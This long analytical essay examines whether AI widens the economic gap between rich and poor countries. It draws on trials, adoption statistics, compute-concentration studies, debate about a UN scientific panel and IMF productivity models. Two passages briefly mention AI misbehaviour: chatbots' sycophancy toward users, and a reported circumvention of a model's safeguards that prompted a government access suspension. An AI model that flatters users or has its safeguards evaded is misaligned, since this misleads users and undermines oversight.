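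Even a clear benefit in Nairobi would not show that Kenya was catching up, since clinics in rich countries might benefit as much. Optimists expect those clinics to benefit less because their care is already better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls for research on whether the trial's findings apply in richer countries.

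The evidence from elsewhere is more limited. In Rwanda, it consists of community health workers' opinions of a translated app. For farming, the Panel describes systems that combine satellite images, weather data and crop conditions to warn of food shortages. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households eat better when such warnings trigger early help, such as cash. But the warnings help only if a government or aid agency pays for the response, so here too the benefit depends on institutions.

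### Teaching

An AI tutor could in principle give every pupil in a crowded class individual help, but pupils who do better while using one may not be learning more. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Türkiye in which two chatbots raised students' practice scores. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the version with guided hints did about as well as the control group.

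So even the better tutor did not measurably raise exam results. The experiment covered only a few sessions, so a good tutor might still help over several years. Türkiye is also an upper-middle-income country, and a poor rural school might lack the computers to use an AI tutor.

The Panel replies that pupils have gained from AI where teachers were well prepared and the tools suited their teaching. For this it cites a study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied children with laptops. The study dates from 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. The Panel's point about training has better support, since teachers who do not use AI most often cite a lack of knowledge and skills as a barrier.

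### Larger gains for less skilled workers

AI may also help weaker workers more than strong ones. The best-known evidence comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents got the assistant at different times, so *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) compares those who had it with those still waiting for it. With AI, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents became both faster and better, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, so its suggestions could pass good agents' methods on to newcomers.

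An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) set writing tasks for 453 professionals and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18% better. The gap between weaker and stronger writers also narrowed.

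Most of the agents in the customer-support study worked in the Philippines. AI improved the English of agents outside the United States, which could help people in poor countries compete for office work from abroad.

However, both studies compared people doing the same task with the same tool, so they don't contradict the Panel's warning about gaps between countries. A support agent in Manila already has a computer, a good internet connection, a manager and American customers. An equally inexperienced farmer or vegetable seller in rural Malawi has none of these, and an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers won't provide them.

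Higher productivity may also not raise incomes in the country where the agents live. If each agent resolves 15% more problems, 87 agents can do the work of 100. With the same number of customer problems to resolve, the employer could cut 13 jobs in the Philippines and keep the savings in the United States. It might instead hire more agents if lower costs bring in more business. The study measures agents' output, so it does not show which of these will happen.

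## The view that spreading AI deepens dependence

Some critics of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI see successes like those at the eye hospitals in Tamil Nadu and the clinics in Nairobi as part of the problem, because each one makes another health service a customer of the companies whose dominance the Panel warns about. The hospitals grade their photographs with Google's software, and the clinics built their adviser on an OpenAI model.

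McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, sets out the argument most fully. Bradley McNeil, who studies the politics of AI governance at McMaster University in Canada, thinks the Panel describes concentration correctly but favours a remedy that makes it worse. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A few companies control most of the computing power, models and expertise that AI requires.
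2. The Panel wants AI to spread quickly, especially in the Global South, to improve health, education, food supplies and productivity.
3. That requires large private investments and technical help, which must come largely from the same companies.
4. As AI spreads, those companies therefore gain users and revenue, and poorer countries come to depend on them more.

McNeil concludes that spreading AI and challenging its concentration are "fundamentally different governance objectives", and that the UN is working to spread AI while deploring the lack of any challenge to its concentration.

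The Panel itself reports the concentration, but McNeil overstates how eagerly it promotes adoption. It says the benefits depend on skills, institutions and monitoring, and it never calls for speed. His point about private money is better supported. The Panel says that investment in infrastructure "need not be entirely public" and lists what attracts investors, such as reliable energy and legal clarity on copyrighted training data. It expects better access to compute to reduce dependency "while opening new markets for suppliers", but McNeil worries that these markets will bring the dependency back.

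The weakest step in the argument is from higher sales to greater dependence. A country depends on a supplier to the extent that losing it would hurt, which varies with the alternatives. Suppose a clinic saves $1,000 a month with one company's model and could save $900 with a rival's. If it lost the first model, it would lose $100 a month in savings, plus the trouble of switching, but without a rival it would lose the full $1,000. The first company may earn the same revenue in both cases.

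McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. But the General Assembly gave the Panel no authority to prescribe policy, and McNeil doesn't specify any such reforms himself.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

McNeil gives the example of a country whose own companies build its data centres but fill them with Nvidia chips, use Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and run OpenAI's models. The country has more AI than before, but its government may have little more control over it. How serious this is depends on whether the technology in question is chips, cloud services or models.

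Chips are the most concentrated layer. *The Compute Hierarchy*, a paper from the Abu Dhabi research institute TRENDS, reports that Nvidia has about 88% of the market for graphics processors used in AI, one Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Even the United States depends on the Taiwanese and Dutch companies. But a country's existing chips keep working if the supplier refuses to sell it more, so a ban takes effect gradually, as the chips age or demand grows.

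Cloud companies rent out computing power and can quickly cut off access to it, so a government may want data centres on its own soil. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu show in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) why that may not give it control. They distinguish how much AI compute is in a country from where the data centres' owners are based and where the chips' sellers are based. They examine nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market.

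ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had AI chips in 132 clusters of data centres across 33 countries. South Africa was the only host in Africa, and Brazil was the only one in South America. A clinic in Ethiopia that used one of these companies' services would have to send its patients' data abroad. The compute in South Africa is still foreign-owned, because all nine companies are American, Chinese or European, and its chips are also made by foreign companies.

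Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries counted as sovereign when judged by ownership. That result follows partly from the choice of companies, because no country outside those regions could have passed. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity. Their method shows whether a site has AI chips but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out. The study is good evidence that a country can host AI chips without controlling them, but it can't measure how much control each country has.

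Foreign ownership matters partly because a government can claim authority over its companies' activities abroad as well as over buildings on its territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data, wherever they store it. An American company operating a data centre in Nairobi may therefore have to answer to both the Kenyan and American governments.

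The researchers compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. The operators of projects worth another 36% of the total value were unknown, so the American share of total value could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The researchers relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 and used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

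Large technology companies now sell products that promise governments more control over AI. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, examined products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. It found that they can increase domestic control over computing, data and local versions of models. But according to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the institute also found that such products often rearrange dependence rather than end it, and could make it harder to escape.

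The developer of a closed model can cut off a user immediately, even if the user's own country runs the data centre. The application, the software that nurses see, is usually the easiest layer to build locally, but it can become hard to replace once a clinic has arranged its records, training and routines around it. Penda, the Kenyan clinic chain, reduced its dependence on any single model by designing its application to work with more than one.

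### The power to withhold access

When Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it chose which organisations could use the model to find flaws in their software. It initially chose about 40, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British financial institutions would get access next.

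In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It did not publish the list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names fourteen countries reported by the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe. India is the only developing country among them, and none is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

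Countries outside the programme still gained something from it. The Panel describes flaws that advanced models found in the Firefox browser and in FFmpeg, software used worldwide to process video. Once developers fix such flaws, users everywhere can install the fixes. But these fixes don't protect software that only one country uses, such as a tax office's own database or a local mobile money system. The countries with the fewest security experts would have gained most from using the model to check such software, but they were the least likely to have access to the model.

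Those countries never had Mythos Preview, so they could not come to rely on it, but on 12 June users lost models they already had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a new model for general use. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all its customers.

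According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the flaw was too minor to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newest Mythos model is available only to organisations the company has vetted.

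This is the best evidence for the critics' fear, because one government cut off users around the world without consulting those users' governments. But it doesn't show that poor countries are at the mercy of American suppliers. The order was not aimed at them, American customers lost the models too, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A clinic with a flexible application could have switched to one of those the same day. A bank that needed the strongest model to find flaws before criminals did would have had more trouble replacing it.

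### Ownership and responsibility

Some critics in the Global South think the Panel is wrong to compare countries at all. Manushya Foundation, a Thai human rights group, calls ownership the report's "boogeyman" in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*, published on 10 July 2026. The group argues that a call centre worker in Manila and a laid-off customer service agent in London have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the AI company that replaced them.

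That is a fair warning against treating a country's gains as its people's gains, but comparing countries still makes sense. If most shareholders in AI companies live in rich countries, and the companies pay most of their taxes there, AI profits will raise average incomes in those countries.

Two coalitions of civil society groups say that communities in the South provide poorly paid labour to help train AI, along with minerals, land, energy and water, but have no power to shape the technology or benefit from it. Their *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), posted by CIPESA, an African member group, calls for richer countries to help pay for locally led AI. It also calls for a publicly owned international computing facility, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

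In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but the Panel's mentions neither people nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments without their own AI researchers will take their whole understanding of AI from the Panel. If officials read that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, they may not think to ask the companies that trained the chatbots to change them.

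Salvaggio makes the Panel sound more careless than it is. The Panel says elsewhere that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and he quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. His complaint that the Panel hardly mentions the workers who label training data is stronger, since that work is one way poor countries already take part in the AI economy.

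Developing countries' governments have their own think tank in Geneva, the South Centre. One of its programme officers set out what they should want from the Panel in April, before it had written its report. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, writing in a personal capacity, names three priorities:

- **Impacts.** The Panel should work out who gains from AI and who pays, including how much value companies extract from developing countries' data and whether profits come from replacing workers.
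- **Access and benefit-sharing.** It should examine access to frontier models, finance for data centres, the transfer of technology and ways to share the proceeds of AI.
- **Governance.** It should map the many forums that discuss AI rules and check whether they neglect developing countries' concerns.

The Panel only partly met the first request. In its economics chapter, it asks who captures the surplus from AI but does not estimate what the data are worth.

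Danish wants poor countries to have more AI and more control over it, and so does the South Centre itself. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries risk "entrenching dependence" on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data. But it supports the proposed Global Fund on AI, which McNeil suspects will serve the big companies, and asks for technology transfer and open-source AI.

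### How far the replies succeed

The South Centre's position assumes that staying out of AI would be worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale may lose some of their sovereignty to those that do.

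Suppose a clinic gains $9,600 a year from a foreign AI model, and suddenly losing access would cost it $20,000 in disruption. On average, using the model is worth the risk unless the chance of losing access is above 48% a year. If the clinic's nurses can no longer work without the model, the disruption might cost $200,000, and a 5% chance a year would be enough to make adoption a loss on average. For most everyday uses, the benefits therefore outweigh the risk of dependence, as long as people keep a way of working without the model. This comparison is less informative about inequality between countries, because a poor country can be better off with AI than without it while the supplier's country gains even more.

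Competition between suppliers protects customers mainly against high prices. If one American company charges too much, a clinic can switch to another, but a US government order could bind them all. A country needs suppliers from more than one jurisdiction to guard against that, and few have them. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data centre operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In 26 countries, all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. Customers can also rent computing power from abroad, so they have more choice than these figures suggest, but competition still only partly protects them from dependence.

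Open-weight models protect better against the threat of withdrawal, because nobody can take back a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The civil society coalitions object that even open models often need proprietary infrastructure to host and distribute them. This objection applies to a national health service with millions of users, but much less to a hospital that can run a small model on its own computer. A country also can't count on getting the next model, because the developer may stop releasing weights.

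The Panel suggests that countries pool their data, money, energy and computing power. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* explains how this could help without making any country self-sufficient. It proposes that countries share just enough computing power to make their dependence reversible, so that they have a fallback when a supplier ignores their rules. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends a similar policy of "managed interdependence", in which governments identify their dependence at each layer, use several suppliers and insist on systems they can move between suppliers.

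Pooling is a sound reply in principle, but it remains a plan. Shared data centres would still need foreign chips, though their owners could keep using the chips they had if a supplier cut them off. Much would depend on who paid. McNeil fears that technology companies will give a global fund computing time, models and training instead of money. If they gave credits for their own cloud services, countries could not spend the credits with another supplier.

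## Is the gap in use and computing power growing?

A country can depend on foreign AI without falling further behind. To show that poor countries are falling further behind, the Panel would need measurements from at least two dates, and it mostly has measurements from one. It describes adoption in the Global South as "lagging far behind", which is a claim about the current size of the gap, but it also writes that unequal access "significantly widens the digital divide", which is a claim that the gap is growing.

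There is little good evidence on how the gap has changed. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimates the number of internet users every year, but the most useful series on national use of AI covers only eighteen months. The Panel gives each country's share of computing power at a single date.

### Computing power

In 2025, according to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters. China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%.

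The American share of about 75% covers only known clusters. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled the list from public information and worked out each cluster's computing power from the number and type of its chips. They estimated that their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025. The American share of all capacity is close to 75% only if the missing clusters are spread across countries in roughly the same way as the listed ones. They may not be, since Chinese companies, for instance, have reasons not to disclose chips that fall under American export controls.

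The Panel does not always keep the qualification. It refers variously to the "500 largest-known" clusters, "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers" and "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity". The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) went further, reporting that the two countries have about 90% of the compute that trains the most capable systems. But the Panel's figure covers only where the clusters are, not how their owners use them.

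An estimate based on the electrical capacity of data centres gives a similar picture. Microsoft's first report on the spread of AI, from November 2025, used International Energy Agency figures for this capacity. InoSMI's Russian summary, *"Разрыв особенно велик"* (2026), reports that the United States and China had 86% of the world total in mid-2025. It is fairly safe to conclude that these two countries have most of the world's compute, though their exact shares are doubtful.

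Neither estimate shows whether the shares are changing. The Panel's investment figures come closest to showing a trend. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, which is around three times the combined spending of the rest of the world. If the United States has three quarters of existing capacity and builds three quarters of new capacity, its share stays at 75%, but the absolute difference between its computing power and everyone else's grows with the total.

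This is only a rough guide, because the five companies also build data centres abroad and spend on things other than AI. It suggests that other countries are adding compute quickly without gaining on the United States.

The Panel's figures also don't separate rich countries from poor ones. The 10% outside the United States and China includes Germany, Japan and the Gulf states as well as Malawi and Bolivia, so almost every rich country is far behind by this measure too. A poor country that had no large AI cluster five years ago and has none today still has 0% of the world's compute, but it would now have to build far more to catch up than it would have then.

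### Notable models

The Panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. These counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on a database kept by Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers include a model if, for example, it set a record on a recognised test, was cited many times or gained many users.

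Choosing which models to count takes judgement. The researchers are probably more likely to notice a model with a paper in English than one that an Indonesian company released for local customers. The count also gives a small research model the same weight as a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

There is some evidence that the American lead over China in notable AI models shrank in relative terms between 2024 and 2025. The previous edition of the AI Index counted 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models for 2024, or 2.7 American models for every Chinese one. In 2025 the ratio was 1.7, though the absolute lead barely changed, from 25 models to 24. Counts from different editions are not strictly comparable, because Epoch adds older models to its database as it learns of them, but the change in the ratio is large.

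Whether this narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries depends on whether China counts as part of the Global South. If it does, the South is catching up quickly in making models. If it doesn't, the South made some of the remaining 13 models, but rich countries such as France, Canada and South Korea probably made many of those.

The United States has 75% of the listed compute but produced 55% of the notable models, while China has 15% of the compute and produced 33% of the models. Relative to its compute, China made about three times as many models as the United States. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, train smaller models, rent compute in other countries, or have compute that the list misses. Any of these explanations would make a country's share of known clusters an unreliable measure of its ability to develop AI.

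Microsoft's first report likewise found that the gap between countries with the most advanced models was shrinking, with China less than six months behind the United States. According to InoSMI, the report listed only seven countries with such models, so this is little evidence of how other countries are faring.

### Use of AI

The most useful figures on national use come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its own software collects, and adjusts it for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems.

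The results are therefore estimates, and they are probably least reliable for poor countries. Where most people go online with a phone rather than a Windows computer, Microsoft observes less of what they do, and the result depends more on the adjustments. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading governments that they need more of both. It acknowledges that no measure is perfect but considers this one the strongest available for comparing countries.

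Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compare the Global North with the Global South up to March 2026. News reports on the next edition, including one from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), extend the comparison to June.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
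| January to June 2025 | about 23% | about 13% | 9.8 | about 1.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points grew from each period to the next. The ratio rose in early 2026 and has hardly moved since. Rounding alone could explain its fall from 1.79 to 1.78. The switch from half-yearly to quarterly figures may have affected the comparison between 2025 and 2026, since more people will have tried AI at least once in six months than in three.

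Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was growing "more than twice as fast" as in the South in early 2026. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. But the South started from a lower level, so the relative growth rates were much closer, at about 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

The United States and Thailand, both in the same series, show how the gap can widen while the ratio shrinks. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use in the United States rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, according to Microsoft and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. In Thailand it rose from 12.4% to 13.4%, according to RYT9. The gap grew from 18.9 to 19.6 percentage points, but American use fell from 2.52 to 2.46 times the Thai level because use grew by 8% in Thailand and 5% in the United States.

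When use rises in both a richer and a poorer country, the gap grows if the richer country gains more points. The ratio of their use falls if the ratio of their gains is smaller than the ratio of their starting levels. The United States gained 1.7 times as many points as Thailand but began with 2.52 times the use, so the gap grew and the ratio fell.

A widening gap in percentage points is normal while a technology is new, and the gap can widen even when a poor country stays the same number of years behind a rich one. Suppose use in a rich country rises from 10% to 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% in successive years, and a poor country follows the same path a year later. The gap is 20 points in the second year, then 30, 20 and 10. The ratio of the rich country's use to the poor country's falls throughout, from 3 to about 1.1.

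The North and the South are both still near the start of such a path, so the widening gap in Microsoft's data is not alarming in itself. The ratio between them is more worrying, because it should have begun to fall slightly if the South were following the North after a fixed delay, and so far it hasn't. The South in mid-2026 was also well below the level the North had reached in the first half of 2025, so it is more than a year behind. The series is too short to show whether that delay is getting longer.

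### Which countries the averages hide

Averages for such large groups can hide big differences between countries. In Microsoft's figures, AI use in South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site. Japan was at 22.5%. The United States has most of the world's compute but ranked only 21st for use. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked far higher, so countries can evidently use AI widely without building much of it.

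At the low end, Microsoft's first report put use at 4.6% in Cambodia and 5.1% in Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, compared with 26.3% in the United States. The average for the South mostly reflects larger countries, above all India (14.2%) and, if Microsoft counts it as part of the South, China (15.4%). If use grew quickly in India but stagnated in the twenty poorest countries, the average would rise and the North–South gap might narrow, even as the poorest countries fell further behind.

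Growth is also uneven between regions. In early 2026, 12 of the 15 fastest-growing markets were in Asia, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Microsoft partly credits better AI performance in Asian languages, which supports the Panel's view that neglecting a language holds back AI use. But some of the biggest gains were in South Korea and Japan, which Microsoft counts as part of the Global North, so their growth widened the gap between North and South.

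### Data from single AI products

Microsoft's data can be checked against other companies' data, but each company can observe only its own customers. The Panel notes that no provider publishes a comparable count across all platforms.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks use of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the working-age people scores 2. This adjusts for differences in population. India, for example, is among the five countries that use Claude most, largely because so many people live there.

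Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had 0.7% higher Claude use per person on average. This relationship predicts that a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person, since 10^0.7 is about 5. By this estimate, use is very unequal between rich and poor countries, but less unequal than income.

In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalyses the data and disputes how far income explains use. When he split the countries into low-, middle- and high-income groups, the link weakened in all three and largely disappeared among middle-income countries. He also objects that Anthropic included the Seychelles, whose extremely high score probably reflects people elsewhere routing their internet traffic through the islands.

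Incomes differ less within a group than across the whole world, which makes any link harder to detect, so some weakening is unsurprising. Strauss's result suggests that income is a bad guide to whether, say, Brazil or Vietnam will use more AI, and that other things, such as language and the kinds of work people do, matter a good deal. It doesn't refute the broad difference between rich and poor countries.

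In January 2026, Anthropic described use between countries as "persistently uneven". In its summary, which the investment professionals' body CFA UK reposted, Anthropic reported little sign that countries were becoming more or less alike. American states, by contrast, were converging fast enough to reach equal use per person within two to five years. Differences in use can evidently shrink quickly where people share a language, a currency and good internet access.

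This is weak evidence about AI as a whole. The January figures came from a million conversations in one week of November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. They also cover only one product, Claude. If people in poor countries mostly use free services from other companies, Claude's data will make their AI use look lower than it is. A competitor's price cut could also change a country's Claude figures even if the number of people using AI there stayed the same.

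The World Bank's mid-2025 count of ChatGPT traffic also covers only one date, so it can't show whether the gap is shrinking. In that count, middle-income countries had slightly more than 40% of the traffic but three quarters of the world's people, so their traffic per person was just over half the world average. In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* compared regions' electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. These conditions may help predict which countries will adopt AI, but they don't measure how many people use it.

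### Internet access

Data on internet access go back much further, and poorer countries are catching up, at least in basic use. In 2026, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, and 2 billion remain offline (ITU, 2026).

The Panel's figure of 25% offline is a reasonable approximation. When it wrote its report, the latest estimate, from ITU's *year in review 2025*, was 2.2 billion people offline in 2025. ITU has since revised that to 2.1 billion, or 26%, and its figure for 2026 is 24%. Such revisions make trends harder to measure. Comparing the original 2025 estimate with the 2026 estimate suggests that the number offline fell by 200 million in a year, but the revised figures suggest a fall of about half that.

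The gap in internet use between rich and poor countries is still much larger than the world average suggests. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. ITU nevertheless describes digital divides as narrowing. Rich countries are close to 100% and have little room to grow, so almost any progress in poor countries now reduces both the gap in percentage points and the ratio. AI use is still nowhere near 100% in most countries.

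The quality of access shows a more mixed trend. CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, reports that fast 5G mobile networks covered 84% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries in 2025. In 2026, coverage was 86% and still 4%, so that gap grew. But the gap in mobile data use shrank, with people in high-income countries using nearly eight times as much data per subscription as those in low-income countries in 2025 and about six times as much in 2026.

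Mobile networks of 3G or better reach 97% of the world's population, so at least seven in eight people who are offline live within range of one. Price is one obstacle to getting online. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the median least developed country, compared with 1.2% worldwide. ITU considers 2% affordable.

Access is only the first condition for using AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. Of 8.1 billion people, 7.4 billion had electricity, 5.5 billion had internet access and 4.2 billion had basic digital skills, according to the figures InoSMI reproduces. Only 1.2 billion used AI. So about 3 billion people had the basics but did not use AI, and more connections alone would not have led them to use it. The internet figure is older than ITU's latest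 count, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

### What would settle the question

The evidence for a widening gap is strongest for AI use measured in percentage points. It is weaker when the gap in use is measured as a ratio, which rose slightly in Microsoft's figures and then stalled, while Anthropic found no clear movement either way. The absolute difference in computing power is almost certainly growing, but the available evidence is consistent with constant shares. The gap in basic internet use is closing. The Panel's unqualified statement that the digital divide is widening is therefore too broad, though nothing in these figures suggests that poor countries as a group are catching up in AI.

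Better data on use would not be hard to collect. National statistical offices could survey a sample of people every year, with the same questions in every country, about whether they used AI, how often and for what. These surveys would include people who use phones, free services or Chinese models, whom American companies' data may miss. The results would need to show low-income countries separately from India and China. AI companies could also publish how many users they have in each country, counted by a common method. The Panel supports both approaches, arguing that statistical systems need updating and that developers should give them more access for measurement.

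To tell whether the gap in computing power is growing, researchers would need regular estimates of the AI chips in each country, including those in unannounced clusters. Chip makers' sales records would help, though chips are often resold or installed outside the buyer's country.

With several years of such data, the ratio of use in high-income countries to use in low-income countries, and the delay before low-income countries reach the same level, would be more informative than the gap in percentage points. Low-income countries would be catching up if their use grew by a larger percentage each year than use in high-income countries and the delay got shorter, even if the gap in points kept growing for a while. If the ratio rose and the delay got longer, the Panel's warning about the digital divide would be right by all three measures.

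## Does a gap in AI become a gap in income?

A country can fall behind in AI without falling behind in income. If a chatbot saves an office worker an hour a day but she spends that hour waiting for a colleague's signature, her country is no richer. A gap in AI could turn into a gap in income in four main ways. Countries that use AI more may become more productive. The owners of models and chips, most of whom live in rich countries, may collect profits from everyone else. Companies in rich countries may use AI for work they now buy from poorer countries, such as answering customers' calls. Governments may lose revenue when AI replaces workers who pay tax.

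Economists have modelled the productivity gains in some detail and have useful data on call centres, but they have much less evidence on profits and taxes.

### A simple formula

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists often estimate how much AI will raise it by multiplying three numbers:

gain ≈ exposed share of work × adoption rate × cost saving

The exposed share is the part of a country's work that AI could affect, for better or worse. The adoption rate is the share of that work for which people use AI.

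As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI could affect 60% of the work in a rich country and 26% in a poor one. People use it for 50% of that work in the rich country and 20% in the poor one, saving 15% of the cost. The rich country would gain 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.15, or 4.5%, and the poor country would gain 0.26 × 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.78%. If the rich country's income was ten times the poor country's before these gains, it would then be 10 × 1.045 / 1.0078, or about 10.37 times.

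If the poor country matched the rich one's adoption rate of 50%, it would gain 1.95%, but the ratio would still rise to about 10.25. In this example, most of the widening comes from differences in the kinds of work people do. A language model can help with more of an accountant's tasks than a farm labourer's, and training the labourer to use AI won't change that.

The poor country could keep up if AI produced larger savings there. With equal adoption, AI would have to cut the cost of the poor country's exposed work by about 35%, compared with 15% in the rich country. With adoption at 20%, it would have to cut that cost by about 87%. Some people expect AI to help poor countries catch up because experts are scarce there, which would require savings on this scale or AI that reaches much more of the work.

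The exposure figures come from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). It puts the share of highly exposed jobs at up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. But these are shares of jobs, and the formula uses shares of economic output. In poor countries, bank clerks and officials usually earn more than farmers, so the exposed jobs probably account for more than 26% of output. If they accounted for 40%, equal adoption would give the poor country a gain of 3%, and the ratio would rise only to about 10.15.

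The formula also leaves out new products, scientific discoveries, the cost of reorganising work and the lost output of people who can't find another job. It counts a saving the same way whoever receives it, so it can't show how much of that saving stays in the country.

### The IMF researchers' estimates

Cerutti and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of how AI's gains might differ between countries. The IMF published it in April 2025 as Working Paper 25/76, in a series that presents researchers' own views rather than the IMF's.

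They began with a benchmark for the growth in productivity and scaled it for each region:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (regional preparedness × regional exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

Preparedness is an IMF index that combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can obtain AI technology freely and 0.5 if it faces restrictions. The benchmark comes from simulations of the British economy, in which the productivity gain over ten years was between 1.3% and 3.4%. Rescaled for the United States, the gain is 1.5% in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one.

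The scaling multiplies exposure by preparedness. In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as schools and hospitals, the United States scores 0.67 for exposure and 0.77 for preparedness, which gives 0.52. Low-income countries score 0.47 and 0.35, which gives 0.16, so their gain in these services is about a third of the American gain.

The researchers then put these gains into a model of the world economy in which households save, firms invest, regions trade and central banks set interest rates. The model divides each economy into services that countries mostly don't trade, ordinary tradable goods, and industries especially exposed to AI, such as finance and telecommunications. The table gives the model's estimates of how much higher AI would make output (GDP) after ten years, assuming free access for everyone.

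| Group of countries | Preparedness | Extra GDP, low scenario | Extra GDP, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
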